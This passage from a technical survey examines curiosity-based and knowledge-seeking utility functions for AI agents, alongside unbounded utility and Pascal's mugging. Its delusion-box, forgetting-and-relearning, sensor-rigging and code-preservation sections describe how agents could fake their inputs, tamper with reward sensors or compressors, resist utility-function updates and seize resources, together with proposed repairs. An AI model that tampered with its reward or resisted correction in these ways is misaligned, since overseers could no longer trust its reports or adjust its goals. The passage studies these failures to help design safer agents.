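In the second language, the program 0 outputs nothing and the program 10 copies the model. The shortest encoding is now an empty model, which takes 1 bit, followed by an ordinary program for the history, for a total of L + k + 1 bits. Using the history as the model takes L + k + 2 bits. The compressor therefore adopts the empty model after the first observation and never changes it. It earns some reward for discarding its initial non-empty model, and nothing afterwards.

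The two languages assign the same Kolmogorov complexity to every string except the empty one. Copying takes one bit more in one language than in the other, and that difference is enough to turn a finite total reward into an infinite one, because the agent can collect the bit again at every step. Theorists usually ignore such constants when measuring a long string, but they can't safely do so when the agent receives the reward repeatedly. Viteri and colleagues designed both languages to make this point, so the examples don't show how an ordinary compressor would behave.

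### A guarantee for finitely many worlds

Viteri and colleagues prove that, under undiscounted information gain or Brier reward, a policy that explores strictly better always has a strictly higher total reward if the number of possible worlds is finite and each has a positive prior probability. If some policy can imitate all the others, the optimal policies are exactly those that can imitate all the others.

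The proof relies on the smallest prior probability, a. If a recipe's average error over the worlds is ε, its error in any single world is at most ε/a, because a larger error in one world would by itself push the average above ε. With 1,000 equally probable worlds, an average error of 0.001% means an error of at most 1% in every world. The alarm example has infinitely many worlds whose probabilities shrink towards zero, so there is no such bound, and the average error can vanish while the worst error stays at ½.

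The guarantee extends to some infinite classes of worlds. The main condition is that every sequence of worlds in the class must contain a subsequence that approaches a world also in the class. The class in the alarm example fails this condition. As the delay grows, its worlds approach one outside the class, in which the inspection indicates that an alarm will come but it never does. The class of all computable worlds also fails, because a sequence of computable worlds can approach an uncomputable one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a knowledge-seeking agent with a Solomonoff prior.

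### A score that rewards every improvement

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any class of worlds, finite or infinite, as long as the agent has finitely many actions and observations. It measures the imitation errors directly. The designer lists experiments T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which consists of following some policy for a fixed number of steps. The list is infinite, but it only has to come arbitrarily close to every possible experiment. Each experiment gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score of a policy is

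score = 1 − Σ weight(j) · error(j), summed over the experiments

where error(j) is the error that remains in imitating experiment j after the policy has run for as long as necessary. A strictly better policy has a lower error for at least one experiment and a higher error for none, so its score must be higher. On the alarm this score leads to inspection, and in the four-bit example it leads to FULL.

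The weights matter when no policy can learn everything. Suppose the agent can use its first action to read one of two unknown bits, and never sees the other. If it reads the first bit with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. The imitation test ranks no value of s above another, because reducing one error increases the other. The score ranks these policies by its weights, so the designer again has to say which facts are worth more.

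No program can calculate the score of every computable policy. Suppose there are two worlds that differ in one hidden bit, which the agent can reveal at any time. For any computer program, there is a policy that runs it one step at a time and reveals the bit only if the program halts. If it does halt, the policy explores as well as one that revealed the bit immediately; otherwise, the policy never learns anything. Calculating the score accurately would therefore determine whether the program halts, which no general method can do.

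The same argument applies to any score that respects the imitation test and gives more for revealing the bit than for waiting forever, which in this example includes undiscounted information gain. Discounting avoids the problem because a bit revealed after a billion steps is then worth almost nothing, so the calculation can stop early. But discounting also makes a late discovery worth less than an early one, while the test treats them as equal. A program can still find a good policy in particular cases, including this one, where revealing the bit at once is obviously best.

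### Twenty-two small tests

To see whether measuring imitation errors helps in practice, Viteri and colleagues compared goals on 22 small problems, each with four or eight possible worlds, two actions and two observations. They designed seven by hand, including one with two noisy sensors and one with an irreversible choice, and generated the other fifteen at random. They computed the policies from the exact rules of each world, so the agents didn't have to learn from experience.

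Each agent acted for three steps. One goal was to minimise the average error in imitating all 128 possible three-step plans, and another was to minimise the largest of those errors. (A three-step plan specifies one of two actions for each of seven situations, which gives 2^7 possibilities.) The evaluation then used the hardest of all 32,768 four-step plans, although neither goal covered four-step plans. Both goals are finite substitutes for the infinite score.

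The table counts problems, and a win means a win for the first goal named. The control in the third row minimises the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy it is compared with.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error against Brier | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest error against Brier | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Average error against the control | 6 | 1 | 15 |
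| Earlier benchmark, imitation error against Brier | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The evaluation measures the same kind of error that the new goals minimise, which may explain why the first two rows seem to favour them. The third row suggests that how the errors are combined also matters. In 21 of its 22 pairs, neither policy's history could imitate the other's exactly, so a win usually meant a different compromise rather than strictly better exploration.

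With more time to act, the results depended on how much error the evaluation allowed. Viteri and colleagues used the three-step histories of six methods as references and counted the problems in which a new policy could imitate all six. With 2% error allowed, the Brier agent succeeded on 6 problems after four steps, while each of the new goals succeeded on 4. After five steps, the Brier agent succeeded on 10, the average-error goal on 14 and the largest-error goal on 16. With 1% error allowed, the Brier agent and the average-error goal tied at 9. Viteri and colleagues did not give each method the same amount of computation.

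The last row of the first table comes from an earlier benchmark with ten problems. It measured how well someone could use the agent's collected history to answer yes-or-no questions about which world was real. Viteri and colleagues decided in advance what result would count as a broad benefit on this benchmark, but they designed the later comparison after looking at its 22 problems, so the earlier benchmark is the fairer test. Their goal missed that standard on the earlier benchmark and never beat the Brier reward, which gives designers no practical reason to replace the Brier reward.

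## Faking the input and tampering with the compressor

The comparisons so far assumed that the agent cannot interfere with its sensors or its memory. If it can, it has other ways to increase its utility.

### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau place a device called a delusion box between the agent and the world. Each action now has two parts. One part acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program d for the box:

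what the agent sees = d(what the world sends)

At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with a program that recolours the picture, or with one that ignores the world and always shows a won game of chess. The box stands for anything the agent can change that affects its inputs, such as tape over a camera or the wiring of a reward sensor.

Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent would do with the box, assuming each has explored enough to think the box probably exists. They call their claims "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments about the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs.

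The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 every time. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and r its average reward without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), so the agent starts using it no later than when

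P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one with an average reward of 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. The agent fakes only the reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and take in information.

The goal-seeking agent earns 1 point, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that point. Suppose three faked observations would be enough, while reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, trying the box is worth at least P/8 and working without it is worth at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is greater than 1/128. Unlike the reward-seeker, it has to replace its observations of the world, so it can no longer see what is happening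 there.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly. A good predictor makes roughly log₂(1/w) mistakes before it learns a world with prior weight w. It needs fewer mistakes to learn that there is *some* box than to learn everything else about the world. If all the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000 and the true world has a weight of 2^−10,000, it makes about 10 mistakes before learning that a box exists and about 10,000 before learning the rest. Once the agent believes that a box probably exists, it programs the box to show something predictable, so it gets the benefits of a dark room without having to find one.

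### Why a self-written input teaches little

The fourth agent is the Square version of the knowledge-seeker, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose 1,024 equally probable worlds all contain a delusion box and differ only in what is behind a door. If the agent programs the box to show a penguin, it will see a penguin in every world, so seeing it rules out none of them, while opening the door could rule out 1,023.

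Ring and Orseau's general argument is similar. An agent that fakes its observations can learn at most that the world contains a box. The worlds with a box have more combined weight than the true world alone, so the agent can rule out more worlds by letting real observations through.

Their conclusion applies to an ideal agent that already knows the true world when it plans, and they only expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent won't use the box "consistently". The agent might use the box a few times to find out how it works, and if it had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to avoid the box.

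The data processing inequality supports a stronger argument about agents that maximise information gain. This theorem implies that altering a signal never makes it more informative. Everitt and Hutter (2016) mention it in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, in connection with a different agent. If an agent that maximises information gain knows the box's program, and the box adds nothing of its own, the agent can't learn more about the world from the altered picture than from the original. It might still choose a program that inverts the colours, since that loses no information.

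### A box with its own unknown bits

Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument about the knowledge-seeker works on the condition that the box can't generate random observations and the agent can't predict the world. If the box contains a physical noise source, the agent can program the box to show something the agent doesn't know in advance.

Suppose the agent can either look through a window at one of 16 equally probable scenes or have the box show the results of ten coin flips. The scene is a fact about the world that the agent doesn't yet know. The table gives the expected score in bits.

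| What the agent watches | Shannon utility | Information gain, with flips as noise | Information gain, with flips as facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture it programmed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The window | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten coin flips in the box | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The Shannon and Square agents both choose the box. The information-gain agent chooses the window only if the coin flips are random in its possible worlds. Ring and Orseau's worlds are all deterministic, so reading the flips counts as learning about the world, and the agent has no reason, on their argument, to prefer the window. The agent has no false beliefs, but it spends its time watching random digits.

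A box with a noise source would also suit an agent that maximises compression progress, though Ring and Orseau don't discuss that case. The agent could program the box to do what the encryption machine does, and gain the same eight billion bits from each key. A box with some memory wouldn't even need a noise source, because it could take the key from unpredictable details in the camera's picture and hide the picture until later.

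### Agents whose code can change

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agent's code part of the world, so that both the agent and its environment can change the code. The reward-seeking agent can get the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. They argue that it therefore has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Their argument covers a special case in which the code can change only into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and receives no reward.

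The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to avoid threats to its code, but gathering information leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to learn. But survival alone gives it no utility, so it keeps exploring, though more cautiously.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard is less enthusiastic because such an agent could still do harm in pursuing its goal, for example by seizing resources that people need.

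In a follow-up, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observe that a real agent's memory is also part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. This matters for any utility function that rewards learning, because an agent that loses its memory can learn the same things again.

### Forgetting and relearning

Schmidhuber's progress formula gives a negative reward when the new compressor is worse than the old one. In the earlier example of the light, the agent has recorded 100 one-bit observations and found a 30-bit rule that reproduces them all. The table shows what the agent could gain if it can damage its compressor by deleting this rule and later find the rule again.

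| What the agent does | Reward for forgetting | Reward for relearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets the rule and relearns it at once | −70 | 70 | 0 |
| Does the same, but nobody measures the loss | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Keeps the rule and watches 1,000 more steps | – | – | 0 |
| Forgets the rule, watches 1,000 more steps, then relearns it | −70 | 1,070 | 1,000 |

The case in the second row could occur in Schmidhuber's scheme for running the compressor separately, because damage to the compressor between the last measurement of one round and the first measurement of the next is left out of the calculation. A designer could prevent this by keeping a protected copy of the last compressor for comparison.

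The exploit in the last row is harder to prevent, because the agent gains even though the formula counts every change. Without the rule, each new observation takes a full bit to encode when it arrives. Relearning the rule then shortens the encoding of all 1,100 observations from 1,100 bits to 30. The agent therefore gains by not knowing the rule when data arrive and relearning it afterwards.

This makes the dark room rewarding again. An agent that forgets how to compress zeros, records a gigabyte of them and then remembers how to compress them gains almost eight billion bits of utility, without encryption or a hidden key.

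The agent would get even more reward from a compressor that is confidently wrong. If the compressor gives a probability of only 1/1,024 to what happens, each one-bit observation takes 10 bits to encode when it arrives, and 1,000 observations yield about 10,000 bits of progress. The earlier limit of about one bit of progress per bit observed no longer applies, because the agent can remove the compressor's option of storing data uncompressed, and the reward is then limited only by how bad a compressor the agent can install.

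Schmidhuber's 2008 paper doesn't discuss deliberate damage, but these results follow from his formula. His basic design offers some protection because the part of the agent that chooses actions can't directly edit the compressor.

However, his appendix considers giving the same goal to a Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. If the machine could prove that forgetting and relearning would increase its total curiosity reward, its rules would allow the change. Ring and Orseau likewise remark that being a Gödel machine wouldn't stop an agent from using the delusion box.

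The sealed test that Mittal and Gupta propose works better against an agent that forgets things in order to relearn them. The test's data are fixed, so no new data arrive while the agent is ignorant, and the loss from forgetting cancels the gain from relearning.

Information gain has a similar problem if the agent can erase its memories. Suppose its utility is the sum, over all observations, of the divergence between its beliefs before and after each one. The agent can read a fixed bit, erase the result and read the bit again, gaining 1 bit each time. Counting the erasure as another change in belief wouldn't help, because divergence is never negative. Using the decrease in entropy instead would solve this, since the erasure would score −1 bit and cancel the gain. Another solution is to score only the divergence of the agent's final beliefs from its original ones, so that rereading the bit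 adds nothing.

### Utilities defined on a learned model

Hibbard's repair for the delusion box is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns the most probable model from a period of training. The designer's utility function then refers to something in that model, and the agent averages over what it doesn't know:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) · u(h, z), summed over the possible histories z of the model's internal states

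His main example is a tiny world with three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also turn on a delusion box that lets it set the two visible variables to any values. The variables follow regular cycles, apart from a random disturbance in 1% of steps. The agent can infer the third variable correctly 99% of the time with the box off, but it can only guess with the box on, and is right half the time.

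Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model leaves the box off. He also argues, using a short computer program to rule out other equally simple rules, that enough training will almost certainly lead the agent to that model.

The repair relies on the agent needing fresh observations to choose its actions well. Hibbard acknowledges that this need disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has an accurate model. The designer also has to describe the goal before seeing the model. The description in the example, "the environment variable that is not observed", works only if exactly one variable in the model fits it. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it has learned.

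Improving the model later changes the utility function, so an agent that wants to maximise its current utility function may try to prevent the update. Hibbard's first solution is to have one system learn the model without acting, and then give the model to a second system that acts.

If a utility function measures the simplicity of objects in the world, this repair stops the agent from faking the measurement. For example, if the agent earns utility for the bits saved by compressing the contents of a warehouse full of disks, holding a picture of zeros in front of the camera no longer helps, because the model still includes the real disks. But the agent can still increase its utility by filling the disks with zeros.

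The repair doesn't prevent forgetting and relearning. If the model included the compressor, it would correctly represent the compressor as getting worse and then better, so the progress would be real.

Information gain fits less easily into Hibbard's scheme because it measures changes in the weights of many possible worlds, whereas his agent settles on a single model after training. The agent could still be rewarded for learning about the current state of that model, but not for discovering that the model is wrong. Hibbard suggests that the knowledge-seeking utility could serve as a temporary goal during training, before the agent switches to its permanent one. Even then, the agent could waste the training period on a delusion box with a noise source.

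### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter treat the reward signal as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function, rather than as the goal. This function is held by a person or program that they call the principal. For each state of the world that an action might produce, the agent predicts what reward its sensor will report and what reward the true utility function would give. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions agree on the probability of every possible reward.

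In their chess example, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the principal wants it to avoid losing and a 1/3 chance that the principal wants it to lose. Losing is worth −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, while a neutral position is worth 0 in both. Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to report 1. It then treats the faked reading as proof that the principal wanted it to lose, so it expects a utility of 1.

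The restriction rules out this action because a rigged sensor is certain to report 1, while the agent thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is really worth 1. If the agent leaves the sensor alone, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, for any permitted action a, the expected utility reduces to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states s and utility functions u

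where C(u) is the agent's prior probability that u is the true utility function. The reported reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent has no incentive to fake it. They also prove that, without the restriction, treating reward as evidence makes no difference, because the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker.

They tested this on a toy problem with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor behaviors. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent's choices were mostly limited to states with an accurate sensor.

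The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate and that at least one permitted action exists. The result that the agent will learn the true utility function also assumes that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. How to build an agent whose predictions agree in this way is still largely an open question.

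This approach offers little to an agent whose designer has written its utility function as a formula about information. The agent has nothing to infer from a reward, and supplying one would bring back the supervision such formulas were meant to avoid. The theorem also doesn't make a bad formula safe. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter show that a utility function that depends on the state of the sensor can reward faking directly. One example is a utility function that counts how many bits zlib saves on the camera's record, which the agent can increase by covering the camera. They prove that the incentive to fake disappears if utility depends only on the rest of the world.

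An information-gain agent's knowledge also depends on its sensors, but this dependence can be useful. Covering the camera usually reduces what the agent can learn, which gives it a reason to keep the camera clear. Making its utility independent of the sensor would remove that reason.

Part of Everitt and Hutter's approach might also apply to forgetting. Their restriction implies that the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function in a particular direction. Similarly, someone who decides to look in a fridge shouldn't expect to become more confident that there is milk inside, unless they plan to hold a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

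A designer could apply the same rule to beliefs about the world, though Everitt and Hutter don't propose this and leave self-modification to a companion paper. If an agent is certain that a bit is 1 and plans to erase that memory, it expects to be only 50% confident afterwards, so the rule would forbid the erasure. The rule would still allow the agent to build an encryption machine, because the agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move before it sees the key.

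## Huge outcomes with short descriptions under the Solomonoff prior

An agent has to build an encryption machine or a disk full of zeros before it can gain utility from one. But if its utility has no upper limit, the mere possibility of an object can also determine what it does. An extremely unlikely outcome can outweigh all others in the expected utility calculation if its utility is large enough. The Solomonoff prior gives some huge outcomes low probabilities, but not nearly low enough to offset their size.

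### Numbers that outgrow their descriptions

Donald Knuth's arrow notation gives short names to enormous numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that operation, which makes 3^^^3 a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high. That number has far more digits than the visible universe has atoms, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. A program of a few lines would compute either number if it had enough time and memory.

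Suppose an agent values each life saved at 1. The prior reduces a promise of N lives to less than one expected life only if the promise's complexity exceeds log₂ N bits. The table compares this threshold with the length of N's name, at eight bits per character.

| Lives promised | Bits needed to offset them | Bits to type the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 | 40 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 332 | 48 |
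| 10^10^100 (a googolplex) | About 3.3 × 10^100 | 72 |
| 3^^^^3 | Too many to write out | 48 |

The agent also needs a description of the world in which someone keeps the promise. If that description takes 10,000 bits, the first two promises are worth practically nothing, but the last two are still worth more than anything else the agent could do. Most numbers as large as a googolplex have a complexity of about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, but the ones people can name have short descriptions.

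### Why the expected utility diverges

The agent has this difficulty whenever its utility is computable and has no upper limit. A program can go through the possible worlds in a fixed order, compute the utility of each, and output the first one with a utility above n². The only part of this program that changes with n is n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. The program's weight is therefore about 2^−log₂ n = 1/n, and it contributes at least about n²/n = n to the expected utility. This contribution grows with n, so the sum does not converge.

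This derivation contains a mistake. The numbers 1/n add up to infinity, so they can't all be weights in a prior whose total is at most 1. The error is in the cost of stating n, because a program also has to mark where the number ends. With the figure used earlier for self-delimiting programs, stating n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, which gives

weight ≈ 2^−c / (n · (log₂ n)²)

contribution ≥ 2^−c · n / (log₂ n)²

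where c is the length of the instructions for searching and for calculating utility. Apart from the factor 2^−c, the contribution is about 10 for n = 1,000, about 2,500 for a million and about 1.1 million for a billion. It still grows without limit, so the corrected argument reaches the same conclusion.

If utility can also be arbitrarily negative, similar programs find worlds with utility below −n². The sum then contains arbitrarily large positive and negative terms, so it does not converge to a finite number in any order of addition.

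The search needs only a computable lower bound on the utility. The argument therefore covers the bits-saved utility, since any compressor gives a lower bound on the bits saved. A disk holding 3^^^^3 zeros, for example, affects the calculations of an agent with this utility whether or not anyone could build it.

### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a general version for an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. He makes four main assumptions:

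- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment.
- A program can calculate, from an environment's code, a positive number that the environment's probability never falls below. Under the Solomonoff prior, 2^−length serves this purpose, up to a constant factor.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions.
- For any number m, a program can find a finite series of observations, continuing what the agent has already seen, that guarantees a utility above m whatever comes afterwards.

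The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find observations that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, expected utility is undefined for every policy. Either way, the agent can't use expected utility to choose what to do.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver function. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list outputs. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a record number, de Blanc constructs an environment that ignores the agent's actions and produces observations with at least that much utility. One divided by the environment's probability is at most a certain computable function, which B exceeds infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each contribute at least 1 to expected utility, so their sum can't be finite. Updating on past observations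 doesn't fix this, because each of these environments reproduces them exactly and so never loses probability.

The Busy Beaver step makes the theorem stronger than the argument from n². The sum diverges even under a prior that penalizes length much more severely, with a weight of 2^−(2^L) for a program of L bits. The theorem still applies because this weight is computable from the program's length.

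The difference in expected utility between two policies also has ever larger terms of both signs. The environments in the proof may cancel in this difference because they ignore the agent's actions, but a program a few bits longer can deliver the huge utility only if the agent turns left next, and another can do the same for turning right.

In his abstract, de Blanc calls all but "maybe one" of his assumptions plausible. He later says the third is perhaps the most philosophically questionable, comparing it to caring about your perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. If utility depends on the world itself, the theorem doesn't apply, and the expectation may or may not converge, depending on the utility function. The argument from n² doesn't need this assumption, as long as a program can calculate the utility of a world. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions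 (work in progress)* attempts a rigorous version of such an argument for a universe that runs on a Turing machine.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves an earlier and simpler theorem about a single choice, in which an agent picks an input to an unknown function and assigns a utility to the output. In this setting, a computable utility function has a finite expected value exactly when it is bounded.

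### Pascal's mugging

The divergence gives other people a way to control the agent. In Yudkowsky's (2007) thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the agent pays five dollars. The story requires a universe outside ours, enormous computing power and a being that would ask for five dollars, so its complexity is considerable. But even if the story's probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying 3^^^^3 by it would leave a number so large that the reduction hardly matters.

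Several readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people if the agent does pay, so the two possibilities cancel. This works only if they cancel almost exactly. People do what they say slightly more often than the opposite, so some difference is likely. If each possibility has a probability of about 10^−1,000 and the stranger's words make one of them more likely by one part in a trillion, the difference is about 10^−1,012, and multiplying 3^^^^3 lives by that still gives an enormous number.

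In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objects that this number is too small to show the problem, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18. A promise can reliably outgrow its complexity penalty only if the promised number involves at least two levels of exponentiation, as a googolplex does.

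The same problem can arise without a mugger. While searching through plans, the agent may consider the hypothesis that tapping a table 41 times makes hidden programmers create 3^^^^3 happy people. A practical agent that considers only hypotheses up to some fixed length would act on the one with the largest predicted benefit. If it had time to consider slightly longer hypotheses, it might find one involving 3^^^^^3 people and act differently. An agent that considered them all would have no ranking of its actions, so even paying the mugger wouldn't be clearly right by its own standards.

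### Bounded utility

De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest fix. A policy's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, so if every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, the expected utility is also between 0 and 1, and therefore finite.

Suppose the utility of N lives is

u(N) = N / (N + 10^10)

and there are ten billion lives already, for a utility of 0.5. No promise can add more than another 0.5. Saving one more life for certain adds about 2.5 × 10^−11, so the agent prefers that to the mugger's offer unless it gives the mugger a better than 1 in 20 billion chance of telling the truth.

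The protection depends on the scale the designer chooses. If 10^30 replaced 10^10 in the formula, the agent would prefer the mugger's offer to saving one life at any probability above about 10^−30. A lower scale gives more protection but makes the agent nearly indifferent to further growth. With the original formula, a civilisation of 10^15 lives has a utility of 0.99999, so the agent would reject any gamble with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everyone, even if winning would produce 3^^^^3 lives.

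People disagree about whether bounding utility is a repair or a change of values. The commenter jsteinhardt argued that nobody would pay five dollars to avoid a 10^−100 chance of anything, however bad. If so, no outcome can be more than 10^100 times as bad as losing five dollars, and people's utilities are already bounded. Another commenter, wedrifid, answered that decisions should follow from a utility function, so someone with an unbounded one should be glad to pay the mugger.

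*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an agent might change its own utility function to become immune to threats. Its example is an agent that wants paperclips and faces a threat to eradicate them throughout an infinite universe. But if the expected utility of every policy is undefined, the agent can't calculate that the change would be an improvement.

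Bounding a utility function also doesn't change which behaviour it rewards. For example, the fraction of bits saved by compression can't exceed 1, but an agent that maximises it still fills its disk with zeros.

### Penalising leverage

Another repair is to make a promise less probable as it gets larger. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the promised payoff, which limits the agent's losses. A mugger could get around a steeper penalty by splitting the promise into smaller ones. If a promise of N lives had a probability of 1/N², an offer of a trillion lives would be worth 10^−12 of a life. But a billion separate offers of 1,000 lives each would together be worth a million lives. The agent should apply the penalty to the total, which may be hard to do if the mugger disguises how the offers are connected.

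The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for a penalty of about 1/N. Only a few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so someone picked at random from everyone who exists has only about a 1/N chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty.

He then pointed out that this could go badly wrong. Someone who assigns a probability of one in a googolplex to a mugger's promise to save a googolplex lives would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to believe it, which is more than human senses can deliver. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and displayed the controls of the simulation, this person would still have to call him a liar. They would also have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the telescope data if it implied that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people.

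The penalty is harmless for numbers on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second.

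For larger numbers, the agent can respond to evidence without believing the mugger. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest. The probability of the promise rises from 1/N to about 10^9/N, so paying him saves about a billion expected lives, whatever N is. This is more sensible than ignoring the sky, but Yudkowsky is uneasy about handing over money while believing it almost certainly does nothing. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake and revise it. He admits that this breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but thinks it reasonable for a mind that can't work out all the consequences of its assumptions in advance.

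A leverage penalty alone isn't enough. Without any evidence, a promise of N lives is worth N · 1/N = 1 life, which is a bargain for five dollars. Promises of N lives, N + 1 lives, N + 2 lives and so on are each worth one life too, so their sum is still infinite. Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the two penalties:

Σ 2^−K · (1/N) · N = Σ 2^−K ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the possible promises. He considered this the best available prior but still called the problem "wide-open".

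The calculation assumes that utility grows no faster than the number of people affected. Yudkowsky extends the penalty from people to any objects that cause and are affected by events, so it could also cover paperclips or the bits on a disk. But the commenter Nick Tarleton had replaced the threat to kill 3^^^^3 people with a threat to create "3^^^^3 units of disutility". If a utility function allows one person's suffering to be that bad, the threat needn't involve the crowd of other people that would make the mugger's position improbable.

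### Charging for running time

A prior that charges for running time, such as the Speed prior from the discussion of hidden seeds, reduces the weight of large worlds without mentioning people. Simulating N lives takes at least N steps, and the prior divides a program's weight by its running time, so a program of L bits contributes at most

N · 2^−L / N = 2^−L

and the contributions of all the programs add up to no more than 1. This charge came to only about 33 bits for a gigabyte of encrypted zeros, but for N lives it is at least log₂ N bits, exactly what the first table required. It also escapes de Blanc's theorem, because nobody can calculate a limit on a program's running time from its code alone.

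The repair fails if utility can grow faster than computation. If N lives are worth N², the contribution is N · 2^−L, and the sum diverges again. An agent that values the number written on a screen has the same problem, because a program can display "3^^^^3" in a few steps.

A larger drawback is that the prior also changes what the agent believes about ordinary things. Yudkowsky calls this approach "a hack that solves the problem" but questions whether it is true. He asks whether such an agent should think the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop. Suppose real galaxies take 10^100 times as many steps to compute as the backdrop. The backdrop then starts with an advantage of 332 bits, and if both worlds send the same light to every telescope, no astronomical observation will reduce it. A coarse simulation of the agent's mind would also be more probable than a universe that follows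 quantum physics in detail.

### Utility limited by complexity

The last repair leaves the prior unchanged and makes value depend on complexity. It started with Michael Vassar's suggestion that any number of identical lives should count as one. There aren't 3^^^^3 different ways to be a human being, so the mugger couldn't threaten that many distinct people. komponisto (2010), in *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, generalised this to handle Tarleton's version of the threat. A scenario with a utility of N, good or bad, would need a complexity of at least about N bits. Naming a huge number would then not be enough to describe a scenario with that much utility.

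The commenter Wei Dai objected that a short program can search through all scenarios until it finds one that a person's brain values at −3^^^^3. The complexity of that scenario is at most the complexity of the brain plus that of the number. komponisto answered that the search works only if the brain can calculate its own utilities. A utility function that obeys the rule can't be both computable and unbounded, so the objection fails. But the agent then has to act on a utility that no program can calculate exactly.

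In Wei Dai's second objection, a simulation contains 3^^^^3 identical copies of a utopian planet and the same number of identical copies of a slightly worse one. Pressing a button turns X of the utopian planets into copies of the worse planet, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits.

Before anyone presses the button, even an atom-by-atom description of both planets would take fewer than 10^60 bits, and stating the number of copies adds very little. Afterwards, a description of the simulation also has to state X, which takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. An agent whose utility *equals* the simulation's complexity would therefore press the button, even though doing so makes some planets worse and none better.

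komponisto replied that complexity only sets an upper limit, and that utility itself should never fall when the number of good planets rises. The agent then has no reason to press the button. But the two conditions together make the number of planets almost irrelevant. Any number of identical utopian planets below 3^^^^3 can be worth no more than 3^^^^3 of them, and the utility of 3^^^^3 can't exceed the complexity of one planet plus perhaps 100 bits. This limit does rise for still larger numbers, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

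For identical planets, the limit on utility grows slowly enough to keep expected utility finite. The chance of a number larger than any that k bits can describe is only about 2^−k, up to a modest factor, and the limit on utility at that point is only just above k. komponisto accepts the drawback, writing that one has to choose between Pascal's mugging, insensitivity to scale and wishful thinking (treating outcomes as improbable because they matter so much).

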